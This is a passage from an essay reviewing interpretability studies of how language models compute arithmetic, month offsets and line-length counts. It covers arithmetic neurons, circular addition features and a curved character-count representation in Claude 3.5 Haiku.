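If they are right, the model calculates the answer and doesn't need to store it. That weakens the claim about content for this task, but not the claim about selectivity, since GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts with all but 1% of its neurons fixed at their average values.

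In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found behavior in individual neurons that sounds much more like the hypothesis. Their main example is "226 − 68 =" in Llama 3 8B. One neuron fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to conditions such as an even first number or a particular remainder. Each condition is far too broad to determine the answer, but the neurons can all raise the score of 158.

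About 200 neurons in each of the upper 16 layers, or 1.5% of each layer, were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. An automatic test matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule. The researchers devised the rules, and a neuron needed only a little over 60% overlap with a rule's prompts to match, so some labels may be imprecise.

Interventions support the labels. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on prompts that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%. Accuracy fell less on prompts that did not fit the rule. They also used the rules to choose which neurons to remove for a given sum, and removing those reduced accuracy far more than removing neurons for unrelated rules.

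The study is good evidence for selectivity and triggering, but it counts against the idea that a triggered part fetches a finished answer. The neurons store rules of thumb, and the model produces 158 only when many of them fire together. The evidence for coupling is mixed. Neurons that respond to the result mostly contribute to the answer independently, while some that respond to only one of the two numbers seem to prepare information for later layers.

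Rules and rotations may be two descriptions of the same neurons. A neuron that reads the period-10 circle would fire for sums with certain last digits, which Nikankin and colleagues would record as a rule about remainders. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons of this kind in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. They fall into separate clusters, each of which computes the sum for a circle with a different period.

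The model uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. When asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues confirmed by activation patching that the addition comes first. Patching activations from "6+8=" into a question about months could make the model answer "February", and patching activations from the August question into a sum could make it answer "14". Even when the model gave the wrong month, patching often showed that it had computed the right total. For prompts like "twenty months after October", this happened in 63% of the interventions.

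These neurons are a very good example of a subroutine, with a recognisable function, few parts and an output that later layers use. The result supports selectivity, triggering and coupling, but the subroutine computes a number that didn't have to appear in the training text. The last step, from 14 to February, might be a lookup, though the patching doesn't show how the model does it.

Models may not all add in the same way. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* also found circles, but in that study the attention layers mainly handled remainders and the feed-forward layers mainly estimated size. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), whether a model trained from scratch on addition develops circles depends on how it divides numbers into tokens. If each number is a single token, the training algorithm also matters.

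### Counting characters on a curve

Many texts in a model's training data have lines of a fixed width. To continue them, the model has to detect when the next word won't fit, although its input is tokens rather than an image of the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, the lines hold up to 50 characters and the current one has reached 42. "Tin" would fit, but "aluminum" would not, so the model starts a new line.

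The model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a twisting curve. The curve lies almost entirely within six dimensions of the residual stream, even though it covers counts from 1 to 150. When the researchers changed only these six dimensions to match a different count, the model's prediction about the line break changed.

A curve allows a comparison that a straight line doesn't. If the model stored the count and the line width as two lengths along the same line, an attention head's score would be their product, which simply grows as either gets larger. On a circle, the dot product of two vectors of length one is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is greatest when they point the same way. A head can then rotate one of them by a fixed angle δ, which makes its score

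cos(θ_count − θ_width + δ)

The score now peaks when the count is slightly below the width. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but some of Claude's heads work in a very similar way, attending strongly to the previous line break as the current line approaches its limit. Several heads use different offsets because a single head's output would be nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17.

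No single component holds the count either. Each important head in the first layer writes an output close to a straight line, and these outputs form a curve only when added together. Heads in the next layer refine that curve.

Gurnee and colleagues also described the process with sparse features, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters. Ten of these features, with two or three active at a time, reproduce the curve quite well. The description is true, but it splits one continuous quantity into many overlapping pieces and one rotation into many separate connections. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". Someone who knew only the features could list which ones excite which others and still miss the simple comparison they implement.

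The result most clearly weakens the claim about content, since no stored fact could give the length of the current line. It also weakens the claim about selectivity, if "selective" means that few parts are active, because the model keeps count along the whole line. But when the researchers removed the dimensions that carry the count, predictions suffered badly only where a new line was due, so the count matters on only a few tokens. Coupling still holds as a continuous form of gating, in which the distance to the edge of the line controls how strongly a head reads from the last line break.

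Context also triggers the computation in this task. Some of the heads that count from the last line break also attend to the characters "@@", which mark the start of a section in files that list changes to code. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the sentence about aluminum without changing the line's length, these heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly.
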